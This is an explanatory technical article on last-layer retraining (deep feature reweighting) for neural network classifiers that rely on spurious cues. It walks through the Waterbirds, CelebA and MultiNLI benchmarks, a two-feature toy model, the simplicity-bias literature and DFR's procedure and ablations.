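# Last-layer retraining on balanced data as evidence that robust features are already learned

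## Shortcuts, groups and the three benchmarks

Last-layer retraining repairs a neural network classifier that has come to depend on a misleading cue. An engineer freezes every layer of the trained network except the last, then fits a new last layer on a small set of examples in which the cue does not predict the label. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduced the best-known version, deep feature reweighting (DFR). It works surprisingly well, and because only the last layer changes, many researchers have concluded that the earlier layers must already have contained what a robust classifier needs after the original training. Much of the evidence comes from a few benchmark datasets, each with a label, a cue that usually goes with it, and a small number of examples where the cue does not match the label.

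### Features and layers

The cue gets into the network through ordinary training. The standard procedure, empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the parameters θ that minimize the average loss over the n training examples:

θ_ERM = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. The formula has no term for whether a pattern holds outside the training data. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) gives the example of a photo collection in which camels mostly stand in deserts and cows do not. A network can then lower its average loss nearly as much by detecting sand as by detecting humps, but it will misjudge a camel on grass. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a more serious case, in which networks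 for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens specific to particular hospitals.

The camel's shape is a core feature, which means it determines the label in every part of the data. The desert is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data overall but not in every part of it. A spurious feature can still be real and easy to see, and it may well be useful on average.

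In a classifier network, every layer except the last forms the feature extractor f, which turns an input x into a vector of numbers z = f(x). The last layer turns z into class scores Wz + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of offsets, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. In ResNet-50, a common image network with 50 layers, z has 2,048 entries. With two classes, the prediction depends only on the sign of a weighted sum of these entries plus a constant, where the weights are the difference between the two rows of W. The last layer can therefore amplify, reduce or cancel the features that f computes, but it cannot compute new ones from the pixels.

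*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) works through a toy version of this last step. The label y is +1 or −1. An attribute a, standing in for the background, equals y in 90% of training examples but only 50% of test examples. One coordinate of the feature vector is y plus a little noise, another is five times the sum of a and a little noise, and the other 1,998 are pure noise. Although the first coordinate alone would separate the classes, logistic regression on 1,000 such examples still relies on the second, because a coordinate with a larger scale needs only a small weight and the fitting procedure favors small weights. It then uses the noise coordinates to fit the training examples where a and y disagree, which doesn't help on new examples. The toy gives the core feature its own coordinate by construction, which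 is not guaranteed in a real network.

### Groups, and what the mean hides

Measuring the damage requires scoring the exceptions separately. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) set up the three benchmarks in their now standard form. It sorts the examples into groups, one for each pairing of a label with a value of the spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. A minority group is one that is rare in training and in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label. Worst-group accuracy is test accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate. Mean accuracy, by convention in this literature, is the average of the group accuracies weighted by each group's share of the training data.

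A hypothetical set of 1,000 bird photographs has 730 landbirds on land, 220 waterbirds on water, 38 landbirds on water and 12 waterbirds on land. A classifier that uses only the background gets the 950 photographs in the first two groups right and the other 50 wrong, so its mean accuracy is 95.0% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. If it got half of each minority group right, its mean accuracy would rise to 97.5%, but its worst-group accuracy would be only 50%. Going from 0% to 100% on the waterbirds on land would raise the mean by just 1.2 points.

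Those proportions come from Waterbirds, the first of the benchmarks, and real networks give results close to both cases. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training after a single pass over the data, their ResNet-50 had a mean accuracy of 93.8% on new images and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, barely better than the background alone would give. After 300 passes, the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%, even though the network by then classified every training image correctly, including those from the minority groups. Perfect accuracy on the rare training examples therefore doesn't show that the network has learned the core feature from them. It may have memorized them instead, as in the toy example.

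### The three datasets

The table below gives LaBonte and colleagues' training and validation counts for the benchmarks, with each group's share of the training set.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Training | Share | Validation |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | landbird | land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 |
| | landbird | water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 |
| | waterbird | land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 |
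| | waterbird | water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 |
| CelebA | non-blond | female | 71,629 | 44.0% | 8,535 |
| | non-blond | male | 66,874 | 41.1% | 8,276 |
| | blond | female | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,874 |
| | blond | male | 1,387 | 0.9% | 182 |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation | 57,498 | 27.9% | 22,814 |
| | contradiction | negation | 11,158 | 5.4% | 4,634 |
| | entailment | no negation | 67,376 | 32.7% | 26,949 |
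| | entailment | negation | 1,521 | 0.7% | 613 |
| | neutral | no negation | 66,630 | 32.3% | 26,655 |
| | neutral | negation | 1,992 | 1.0% | 797 |

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs in CUB, a collection annotated by species, and pasting them onto scenes from the Places collection. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other birds count as landbirds. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

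In the Waterbirds validation and test sets, half the birds in each class are on land and half are on water, although landbirds still outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. Sagawa and colleagues did this because the dataset is small, and at the training proportions the rare groups would have had too few test images for a reliable estimate. They could do it only for Waterbirds, the one benchmark whose images they generated themselves. Mean accuracy is weighted because a classifier that used only the background would score 50% on a plain count of the test images, but 95% on data that looks like the training set. The split also affects methods that fit a last layer on the validation data, as DFR does. Class and background are already uncorrelated in that data, and LaBonte and colleagues point out that a method can gain from training on it without explicitly balancing the groups.

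The largest group in Waterbirds is landbirds on land, and the smallest is waterbirds on land, but at least two papers attach the sizes to the wrong groups. Kirichenko and colleagues list 3,498 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on water in their text. *Mind the GAP* (2024) likewise describes waterbirds on water as 73% of the images. The error appears to be confined to the descriptions.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces. The task is to say whether the person's hair is blond, and the spurious feature is gender, taken from the dataset's own "male" annotation. The training set has about 16 blond women for every blond man. Unlike in Waterbirds, the spurious feature is strong evidence for only one label. Being male strongly suggests "not blond", since 98.0% of men are not blond, but being female is no reason to guess "blond", since only 24.2% of women are. Blond men are therefore the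 only minority group. Blond people of either gender make up just 14.9% of the training set, so a network can fail on blond men partly because blond hair is rare and partly because it associates being male with not being blond.

MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The spurious feature is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence. Crowdworkers wrote many of the contradictions by negating something, so 76.1% of the training pairs with such a word are contradictions. The hard cases are the entailment and neutral pairs that contain one. The official test set's labels are hidden behind an online leaderboard, so Sagawa and colleagues pooled the public data and reshuffled it into 50% training, 20% validation and 30% test, which leaves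 more examples of the rare groups for measurement. MultiNLI is the only one of the three benchmarks whose classes start out almost equal in size, so balancing the classes changes almost nothing here.

By these counts, the three shortcuts also differ greatly in how well they predict the label. Always answering "landbird" would be right for 76.8% of the Waterbirds training images, and answering from the background would be right for 95.0%. In CelebA, always answering "not blond" is right 85.1% of the time, and knowing gender alone doesn't improve on that, since most women are not blond either. Gender can improve accuracy only in combination with other features. In MultiNLI, using the negation words raises a guesser's accuracy from 33.4% to 38.1%, because only about 7% of the pairs contain one. A network could therefore do well on Waterbirds using the background alone, but one that does well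 on MultiNLI must have learned a good deal about meaning, whether or not it also uses negation. Evidence that a network learned the core feature is more informative on a dataset where it could have done well without that feature.

Papers usually use the same networks. For the two image datasets, researchers take a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and continue training it on the benchmark. For MultiNLI they do the same with BERT, a language model already trained on books and English Wikipedia. Some of the final network's features may therefore come from the earlier training rather than the benchmark. Sagawa and colleagues trained these networks to convergence with ordinary training and measured a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA, against a mean of 94.8%, and 65.7% on MultiNLI, against a mean of 82.5%.

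### Label errors in Waterbirds

Some Waterbirds labels are wrong. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, found landbirds labeled "waterbird" and attributed the errors to similar species names. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, identify the mislabeled species as the Western Wood-Pewee, the Eastern Towhee and the Western Meadowlark. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also found that some background scenes already contained birds, so an image labeled "landbird" might also show a waterbird.

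The wrong species labels do the most harm in the smallest training group, waterbirds on land, where the benchmark is most sensitive. A towhee in a forest is labelled as a waterbird, so a network that correctly classifies it as a landbird is marked wrong. Even a network that classified every bird correctly would therefore have a worst-group accuracy below 100% on the original labels.

How far below is uncertain. After Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the images with extra birds, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, which they compared with the 60% that Sagawa's group had reported. Not all of that gain can come from the cleaning, because Kirichenko and colleagues got 74.9% from ordinary training on the original data. Jo and colleagues made a tighter comparison by running group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), the standard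 method for training a whole network to do well on every group, with both the original and the corrected labels. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%. On the data that Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues had cleaned earlier, Group DRO reached 89.3%, which is lower than Jo's result with the original labels, but the spread between runs was 3.1 points.

If the 3.5-point gain is about right, it is larger than many of the reported differences between methods. On the original labels, the five methods that Jo and colleagues compare using full group labels all score between 89.2% and 90.8%. LaBonte and colleagues knew about the label errors but kept the original labels so that their results would be comparable with earlier work.

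## The argument that core features are learned but underweighted

A network may misclassify a waterbird in a forest because its feature extractor computes nothing useful about the bird. It may also compute useful features of the bird but give the background so much weight in the last layer that those features rarely change the prediction. If retraining the last layer on balanced data corrects such errors, that is evidence for the second explanation, though its strength depends on what it means for the bird to be "in the features".

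### Decodable, used and learned

A feature is decodable if a linear classifier can recover it from the frozen feature vector z. Researchers check this by training such a classifier on some examples and testing it on others. A network uses a feature if its predictions change when that feature changes and the rest of the input stays the same. A network learned a feature in a particular training run if the run made the feature decodable or more decodable. To show this, researchers have to compare the network after the run with the same network before it.

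If a network uses a feature, that feature must be at least partly decodable from z, because the class scores are a linear function of z. The other inferences aren't safe. For example, a feature can be decodable without having been learned. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) fitted linear decoders to the upper layers of networks with random weights, using synthetic images that varied in shape, texture and color. Color was perfectly decodable from an untrained ResNet-50. For large letters built out of small copies of another letter, decoders on an untrained AlexNet (an older image network) identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

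### A two-feature example

A case with just two features shows how a classifier can contain everything it needs and still fail a minority group. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature is c = y + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with variance 1. The spurious feature s equals y in 95% of examples and −y in the rest. The best classifier for these data compares the probabilities of the two labels:

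log [P(y = +1 | c, s) / P(y = −1 | c, s)] = 2c + s · ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2c + 2.94s

The 2c comes from the ratio of the two bell curves, centered on +1 and −1, and the 2.94 is the logarithm of the 19-to-1 odds that s is right. The classifier predicts +1 when the sum is positive, or c + 1.47s > 0.

The two classes are symmetric, so it's enough to work through y = +1. If s agrees with y, the prediction is correct when c > −1.47, which requires ε > −2.47 and happens 99.3% of the time. If s disagrees, the prediction is correct when c > 1.47, which requires ε > 0.47 and happens only 31.8% of the time. Average accuracy is therefore 0.95 × 99.3 + 0.05 × 31.8, or 96.0%.

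On balanced data, s equals y half the time, so the term for s becomes ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The refitted classifier then predicts +1 when c > 0. It is right whenever ε > −1, which has probability 84.1% in every group.

| Classifier | s agrees with y | s disagrees | Mean at 95% correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spurious feature only | 100% | 0% | 95.0% |
| Best for the 95% data | 99.3% | 31.8% | 96.0% |
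| Refitted on balanced data | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

No classifier using these two features can exceed 84.1% accuracy in its worst group. For a given value of s, the two labels differ only in c, so the accuracy averaged over the labels can't exceed 84.1%, and at least one of the two groups must be at or below that figure.

Refitting leaves the weight on the core feature at 2 and reduces the weight on the spurious feature from 2.94 to zero. The core feature was therefore "underweighted" only relative to the spurious one. The original fit was not a mistake, since the refitted classifier is 12 points worse on data like the training data. A lemma in *NeuronTune* (2025) gives a similar result for a linear model, in which last-layer retraining leaves a spurious weight proportional to 2p − 1. Here p is the share of retraining examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, so the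 factor is 0.9 at p = 0.95 and zero on balanced data.

Doubling the standard deviation of the noise in c greatly widens the gap between how much the classifier uses the core feature and how well that feature can be decoded. The best classifier for the 95% data then gets only 0.7% of minority-group examples right, and anyone looking at its predictions would conclude that it couldn't access the core feature. Refitting a classifier to the same two features on balanced data still gives 69.1% accuracy in every group.

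### Birds over plain grey

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the same situation in Waterbirds by removing the background. They regenerated the benchmark and kept a second copy of each image with the bird on plain grey. They then trained ResNet-50s, starting from ImageNet weights, at correlation strengths of 50%, 95% (the standard set) and 100%. For 100% they discarded every minority-group image, and for 50% they swapped as few backgrounds as possible. They tested each network on ordinary and grey images without refitting anything. They also reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the spurious feature, and tested those networks on scenes with no bird.

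The table gives their worst-group accuracies.

| Training images | Bird task: ordinary | Bird task: bird on grey | Background task: ordinary | Background task: scene alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% correlation | 91.9% | 94.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| 95% correlation | 73.8% | 93.7% | 77.4% | 93.1% |
| 100% correlation | 38.4% | 94.0% | 36.1% | 92.7% |
| Core feature alone | 75.2% | 95.5% | 91.8% | 92.4% |

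The network trained at 100% correlation is the striking case. Nothing in its benchmark training rewarded telling the bird from the background, and on ordinary images it got barely more than a third of its worst group right. On grey it reached 94.0%, within two points of a network trained on grey images from the start. (With the background gone, the groups differ only in the kind of bird, so the worst-group figure is simply the accuracy on the harder class.)

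In the reversed task, where the label was the background and the bird was correlated with it, the network relied on the bird but still classified scenes without birds about as well as a network trained only on such scenes. Which feature acts as the shortcut therefore depends on which one supplies the label, not just on whether networks find backgrounds easier than objects.

The network in the last row of the table was trained only on birds over grey, so it could not have learned the link between birds and backgrounds from the benchmark. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was still only 75.2%, about the same as the 73.8% of the network trained on the standard set. Some of the failure on ordinary images may therefore come from distraction by scenery rather than a learned shortcut. The scene-only network's accuracy does not drop similarly when birds appear.

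To see why removing the background helped so much, Kirichenko and colleagues compared the network's scores for the composite image, the bird on grey and the scene alone. They found that the bird and scene scores added up to nearly the composite score, which they call logit additivity (a logit is a class score before its conversion to a probability). The two-feature classifier has this property exactly, since its score is 2c + 2.94s. Setting s to zero leaves 2c, and accuracy goes to 84.1% in every group without refitting. The grey images gave the same pattern.

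One catch is that a network may not treat plain grey as neutral. Kirichenko and colleagues raise this problem for another dataset, where blanking out half of an image could make it resemble one of the classes. The high accuracy on the harder class suggests that grey did little harm in Waterbirds, but that depends on the particular network.

The other catch is more serious for last-layer retraining. Suppose the feature extractor in the two-feature example output only a single number, h = c + 1.47s. The scores would still add up exactly, and removing the background would still give 84.1% accuracy. But a new last layer could only rescale h or move its cutoff. On balanced data the symmetry of the problem keeps the cutoff at zero, so accuracy on the minority groups would stay at 31.8% however many balanced examples were used. The core and spurious features are then entangled, meaning that the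 same units respond to both and a linear layer cannot fully separate them. The refitting experiments were needed because the grey images show only that the original network used the bird, not that a linear layer can separate the bird from the background on ordinary images.

### The view that networks ignore complex features

These results surprised people because two papers from 2020 had pointed the other way. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify well using that feature. They built datasets in which one simple feature and many complex ones each determined the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values across the examples, which destroys its relation to the label.

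Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to chance accuracy, while shuffling all the complex features at once barely changed even their scores. This held with 249 complex features and one simple one. The same happened with images that stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy using the digit, and their predictions did not depend on the photograph, although one of the four reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

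In the two-feature example, the weight on the spurious feature maximizes average accuracy. But Shah and colleagues found that networks can rely on a simple feature even when doing so lowers their accuracy. They added noise to the simple feature so that it predicted only 95% of labels, and left the complex features perfectly predictive. Fully connected networks still scored about 95% on test data, and fell to chance when the simple feature was shuffled. So a network may rely on a shortcut because it is informative or because it is easy to learn, and only the first reason is justified by the goal of maximizing average accuracy.

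These shuffling tests all measure which features the network uses for its predictions. They don't test whether a new linear classifier could classify the photograph from the frozen features. Shah and colleagues also prove a theorem about what the hidden layer learns. When a network with one hidden layer is trained on data with one simple and one complex coordinate, the hidden units' weights on the complex coordinate stay close to their small random starting values, so the hidden layer learns almost nothing from that coordinate.

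Hermann and Lampinen measured decodability directly and found mixed support for this argument. When shape and color both predicted the label perfectly, color became nearly perfectly decodable, while shape became less decodable in some layers than it had been before training. Features suppressed this way often remained partly decodable. In a harder test with 32-bit strings, a linear layer could extract the easy feature, while the hard one required computing parity. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the networks preferred the easy feature even when it matched only 80% of the time. Decoders could reliably recover the hard feature only from networks that used it, and nonlinear decoders did hardly any better, so in the other networks last-layer retraining would have no reliably decodable hard feature to reweight.

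Later work qualifies this account. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) treats complexity as one of several influences on what a network represents. In the theoretical model of *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a network learns the spurious feature faster at the start of training if βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ, where βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is how often the spurious feature agrees with the label. At 95% agreement, the spurious feature needs to be only about 11% stronger than the core one. The network may still learn the core feature later, so this result is compatible with good features at the end of training.

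In their abstract, Kirichenko and colleagues call their findings contrary to the two 2020 papers, but they later say the findings don't contradict Shah's. The later statement seems right, because they reran the stacked-image tests with a linear decoder on networks trained from scratch and could recover the complex half, the photograph, in all but the hardest setting. A network can ignore the photograph when making predictions even if the photograph can be decoded from its features. The remaining disagreement is over Hermann and Lampinen's parity task, and resolving it depends on whether the core features in real datasets are more like birds or more like parity.

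### Earlier cases of refitting a classifier

Other researchers had already refitted classifiers on frozen features for related problems. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) studied datasets in which some classes are very rare. The version of ImageNet they used has 1,000 classes with between 5 and 1,280 training images each. A network trained normally scored 44.4% overall on a balanced test and 7.7% on classes with fewer than 20 training images. They then froze the feature extractor and retrained the classifier, sampling all classes equally often. Overall accuracy rose to 49.5%, and accuracy on the rarest classes rose to 27.0%.

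Retraining more of the network did worse, with 46.3% for retraining everything at the standard learning rate and 48.9% for retraining the last block with the classifier. Kang and colleagues also noticed that the weight vectors of common classes had grown longer than those of rare classes. Shrinking the longer vectors by a formula, without any retraining, brought overall accuracy to 49.4%, which is direct evidence of misplaced weight.

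Correcting for a rare class is easier than correcting for a shortcut. Lengthening or shortening a class's weight vector favors or disfavors the whole class, but making the classifier use the bird instead of the background requires changing the vector's direction.

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, applied the idea to groups. They asked whether the bias in networks trained on CelebA and Waterbirds comes from the representation or the classification layer, and tried two corrections. The first froze the features and retrained the classifier, for example after removing examples from the dominant groups. The second kept the classifier and changed its score cutoff according to the value of the spurious attribute. They found such corrections competitive with changing the training itself, and concluded that ordinary training produces reasonable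 features and scores.

Of the two repairs, retraining the last layer is the better evidence for that. In the entangled version of the two-feature example, where the extractor outputs only h = c + 1.47s, retraining the last layer doesn't help. But someone who knows s can still reach 84.1% accuracy in every group by using a cutoff of 1.47 when s = +1 and −1.47 when s = −1, which is equivalent to checking whether c > 0. The correction gets the missing information about the background from outside the network.

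At about the same time as Kirichenko's group, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski reached a similar conclusion about domain generalization in *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022). In domain generalization, a classifier has to work on a kind of data it wasn't trained on, such as images in a new style. They trained a ResNet-50 on several domains, froze it, and fitted a new linear classifier with data from both the training domains and the test domain. They call this "cheating", since the test domain is supposed to be unavailable. The new classifier beat the best existing methods by roughly 10 to 15 points and usually came close to a network trained end to end on all the domains, though on a few domains it fell about 5 points short.

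Rosenfeld and colleagues ran a control to test whether a large pretrained network has so many features that a linear classifier can fit anything with them. If so, the same cheating refit should work without any training on the benchmark, but it did not do so reliably. They also caution that features can be sufficient for good predictions without corresponding to meaningful concepts, so a good refit does not by itself show that the network has a feature for "bird".

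### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case that ordinary training learns the core features and merely gives them too little weight needs four premises:

1. The refitted network nearly matches full robust training.
2. A linear layer can use only what is decodable from the frozen features.
3. Those features came from the biased training run, and not from pretraining or the balanced set.
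4. The gain comes from moving weight off the spurious feature.

Last-layer retraining matches full robust training, and a linear layer is limited in what it can compute. Together, these premises establish that the core features are decodable, about as well as robust training could make them. They don't establish that the features are learned, which also requires the premise about where they came from, or that they are underweighted, which requires the premise about where the gain comes from.

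One premise of the argument is that DFR nearly matches robust training. A shortfall well beyond the spread between runs, on datasets where robust training does well, would refute it. So would a match that disappears once both methods get the same data. Equal data matters because DFR fits its last layer on group-labeled examples that Group DRO normally uses only to choose settings. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) made the comparison more informative by refitting the last layer of both networks. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy went from 68.8% to 91.1% for ordinary training and from 90.6% to 90.0% for Group DRO. If Group DRO had learned much better features, it should have kept its lead after the refit.

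Matching Group DRO does not make ordinary features the best available. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) applies refitting to a network trained with an extra loss term meant to improve its features, and reports that better features and better refitting complement each other. The argument requires only that refitting match Group DRO, not that the network have nothing left to learn.

Almost by definition, a retrained linear layer can only use information already present in its input features. This would not hold if information about the core feature entered some other way, such as through a correction that is given the background at prediction time. High accuracy on the reweighting set is also not evidence that the features contain this information. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues fit 2,048 features to about 500 examples, which leaves enough freedom to fit almost any labels, so the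 test has to be accuracy on new images.

If last-layer retraining fails, that is only weak evidence that the network didn't learn the core feature. A ResNet averages its features over all positions in the image before the last layer, which can mix a bird's features with those of its surroundings. *Deep Attention Reweighting* keeps the trained network frozen and replaces this averaging with a learned weighting of positions. If a method like this succeeds where last-layer retraining fails, the network had already computed the core feature, but the last layer couldn't use it.

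If refitting the last layer of a network that had never trained on the benchmark gave the same accuracy, that would refute the premise that the biased training run taught the network its core features. An ImageNet network is the obvious candidate, and Hermann and Lampinen's results are a reason to try an untrained one too. Another test is to train a whole network on the balanced set alone. If that network is equally accurate, the biased training run contributed nothing. The control by Rosenfeld and colleagues supports the premise for their own benchmarks. The grey-background results can't settle the question for Waterbirds, because the network trained without minority examples may have reached 94.0% largely by using features learned from ImageNet.

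In the two-feature example, refitting helps only by removing the weight on the shortcut s. Real refits also change other things. A balanced set equalizes the classes, which by itself would help with CelebA's shortage of blond people, and a held-out set contains examples that the network hasn't memorized. The premise that the gain comes from relying less on the shortcut would be false if a refit on data that kept the shortcut intact gave the same improvement, or if changing the background still shifted the refitted network's predictions as much as before.

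Recent work has begun to test these alternatives. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) notes that retraining can raise worst-group accuracy even when the held-out set is imbalanced. One possible reason is that long training tends to pull the features of each class's training examples toward a single point, an effect called neural collapse, which new examples might counteract. The paper's experiments did not support that explanation.

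## Deep feature reweighting step by step

Worst-group accuracy after a refit depends on both the frozen features and how researchers fit the new layer. Many different last layers can classify the reweighting set perfectly, and some do much better than others on new images.

### The procedure

Kirichenko and colleagues carry out DFR in six steps:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the ordinary training set, without group labels, rebalancing or early stopping. They make 100 passes over the data for Waterbirds, 50 for CelebA and 5 for MultiNLI.
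2. Run held-out examples through the feature extractor once and save their feature vectors. On the benchmarks, the held-out examples are the validation set.
3. Standardize the features by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, using statistics from the reweighting set.
4. Draw a group-balanced subset: every example from the smallest group, and a random sample of the same size from each of the others.
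5. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one to this subset by logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which charges for the absolute size of the weights.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 ten times with new random samples, and average the ten sets of weights.

For two classes, coded as y = +1 and y = −1, step 5 finds the weights w and offset b that minimize

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b))) + (1/C) Σⱼ |wⱼ|

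The first sum runs over the examples in the subset and grows when the score w·zᵢ + b has the wrong sign. The second runs over the features. The constant C sets the balance between them, and a smaller C means a stronger penalty. The objective doesn't include group labels, so they affect the fit only through the choice of examples in step 4 and the choice of C. Averaging the weights in step 6 is the same as averaging the ten classifiers' scores, because the score is linear in the weights.

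The refit takes little compute because each example passes through the extractor only once. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet network on 1.2 million saved feature vectors in minutes on one GPU.

DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI. Mean accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds, from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA, and from 82.8% to 82.1% on MultiNLI.

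### Fitting 2,048 weights to 532 examples

The smallest group in the validation set determines how much data each fit can use.

| Dataset | Smallest group | Number of groups | Examples per fit | Features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 133 | 4 | 532 | 2,048 |
| CelebA | 182 | 4 | 728 | 2,048 |
| MultiNLI | 613 | 6 | 3,678 | 768 |

On the two image datasets, the features outnumber the examples, so a perfect fit is usually possible. Logistic regression without a penalty then has no best solution, because doubling all the weights of a perfect classifier always lowers the loss. In DFR, the penalty determines which classifier is chosen.

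The L1 penalty leaves out features by keeping their weights at exactly zero. It adds 1/C to the objective for each unit of weight, even near zero, so a weight stays at zero unless moving it away from zero would lower the loss by more than 1/C per unit. A squared (L2) penalty adds almost nothing near zero, so nearly every feature gets at least a small weight, including features that match the labels only by chance.

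Suppose all the weights start at zero, so that each of the 532 Waterbirds examples has a predicted probability of one half. As the weight on a feature grows, the loss initially falls at a rate of 133Δ, where Δ is the gap between the feature's average for waterbirds and its average for landbirds, in standard deviations. Under the L1 penalty, the feature gets a nonzero weight only if 133Δ is greater than 1/C, which means Δ must be above 0.75 when C = 0.01 but only above 0.0075 when C = 1.

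In a sample of this size, a feature unrelated to the label would typically have a gap of about 0.09 by chance, so more than nine in ten such features would pass at C = 1. At C = 0.03 the threshold is 0.25, and only about 8 in 2,048 would pass. The test changes as features enter the classifier, because examples it already gets right with confidence count for less.

Removing the L1 penalty reduced worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues only compared results with and without L1, so these figures don't show that it works better than other penalties. In a separate experiment with up to 45,000 ImageNet images, they switched to L2, explaining that L1 was unnecessary with so many examples.

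### Choosing the penalty and averaging the fits

Kirichenko and colleagues consider seven values of C, from 1 down to 0.01. They split the validation set in half, fit the layer on one half with each value, and keep the value with the highest worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then use that value for the final ten fits, which draw on the full validation set. This lets them choose C using examples the candidate layers were not fit on, while keeping every held-out example available for the final layer.

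The choice of C is noisy on Waterbirds. Half the validation set contains only about 67 waterbirds on land, so one image changes that group's accuracy by 1.5 points, and the standard error is about 3.3 points if the true accuracy is 92%. The final fit also uses twice as many examples as the trial fits, which roughly doubles the loss term but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the same C gives a relatively weaker penalty. Holstege and colleagues avoid this change in relative penalty in their version of DFR by defining the penalty relative to the average loss per example.

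The repeated draws in step 6 help more when a single draw discards more of the data. On Waterbirds, every draw contains the same 266 waterbirds, and only the landbirds change. Ten draws together include all but about 4% of the landbirds. On CelebA, one draw uses 2% of the non-blond women in the validation set, and ten draws use about 19%. Averaging matters more on CelebA, where Kirichenko and colleagues got 85% worst-group accuracy from a single fit and 88.6% from the average of three. Further fits added little.

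### How much the first training run matters

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether a badly biased network is a poor starting point for DFR. They trained networks on Waterbirds with eight combinations of learning rate, batch size, weight decay (a penalty on the size of the network's weights) and data augmentation (random cropping and flipping of the training images), then applied DFR to each network.

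| Learning rate | Weight decay | Batch size | Augmentation | Before DFR | After DFR |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 32 | yes | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 32 | no | 73.4% | 90.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 32 | yes | 24.1% | 88.0% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 32 | no | 66.4% | 90.1% |
| 0.003 | 0.001 | 32 | yes | 71.5% | 91.9% |
| 0.003 | 0.001 | 32 | no | 76.5% | 89.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 64 | yes | 73.5% | 93.1% |
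| 0.001 | 0.001 | 64 | no | 69.5% | 89.0% |

Worst-group accuracy varied by 52 points across the networks before DFR and by only 5 points afterwards. The network that scored 24.1% before DFR reached 88.0%, so most of its failures on the minority groups came from the last layer. Its features were probably still somewhat worse than the others', since it still had the lowest worst-group accuracy after DFR.

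The 24.1% comes from a single run, however. In the grey-background experiments, a network trained with the same four settings but for 50 passes over the data scored 73.8% on a regenerated copy of the dataset, so the 24.1% may be partly due to when training stopped.

A network's score before DFR poorly predicts its score afterwards. The network with the best original score, 76.5%, came sixth of eight after refitting. Augmentation improved the refitted score by 2 to 4 points in three of the four pairs and reduced it by 2 points in the other. On CelebA, four combinations scored between 40.6% and 46.9% before DFR and between 85.6% and 88.3% after it.

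### Why the refit needs new examples

Holding data out leaves less for training, and the training set already contains minority examples. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore tried drawing the balanced subsets from the original training data.

| Data for the refit | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Held-out | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |
| Original training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% |
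| Original training data, minority groups left out of the first training | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% |

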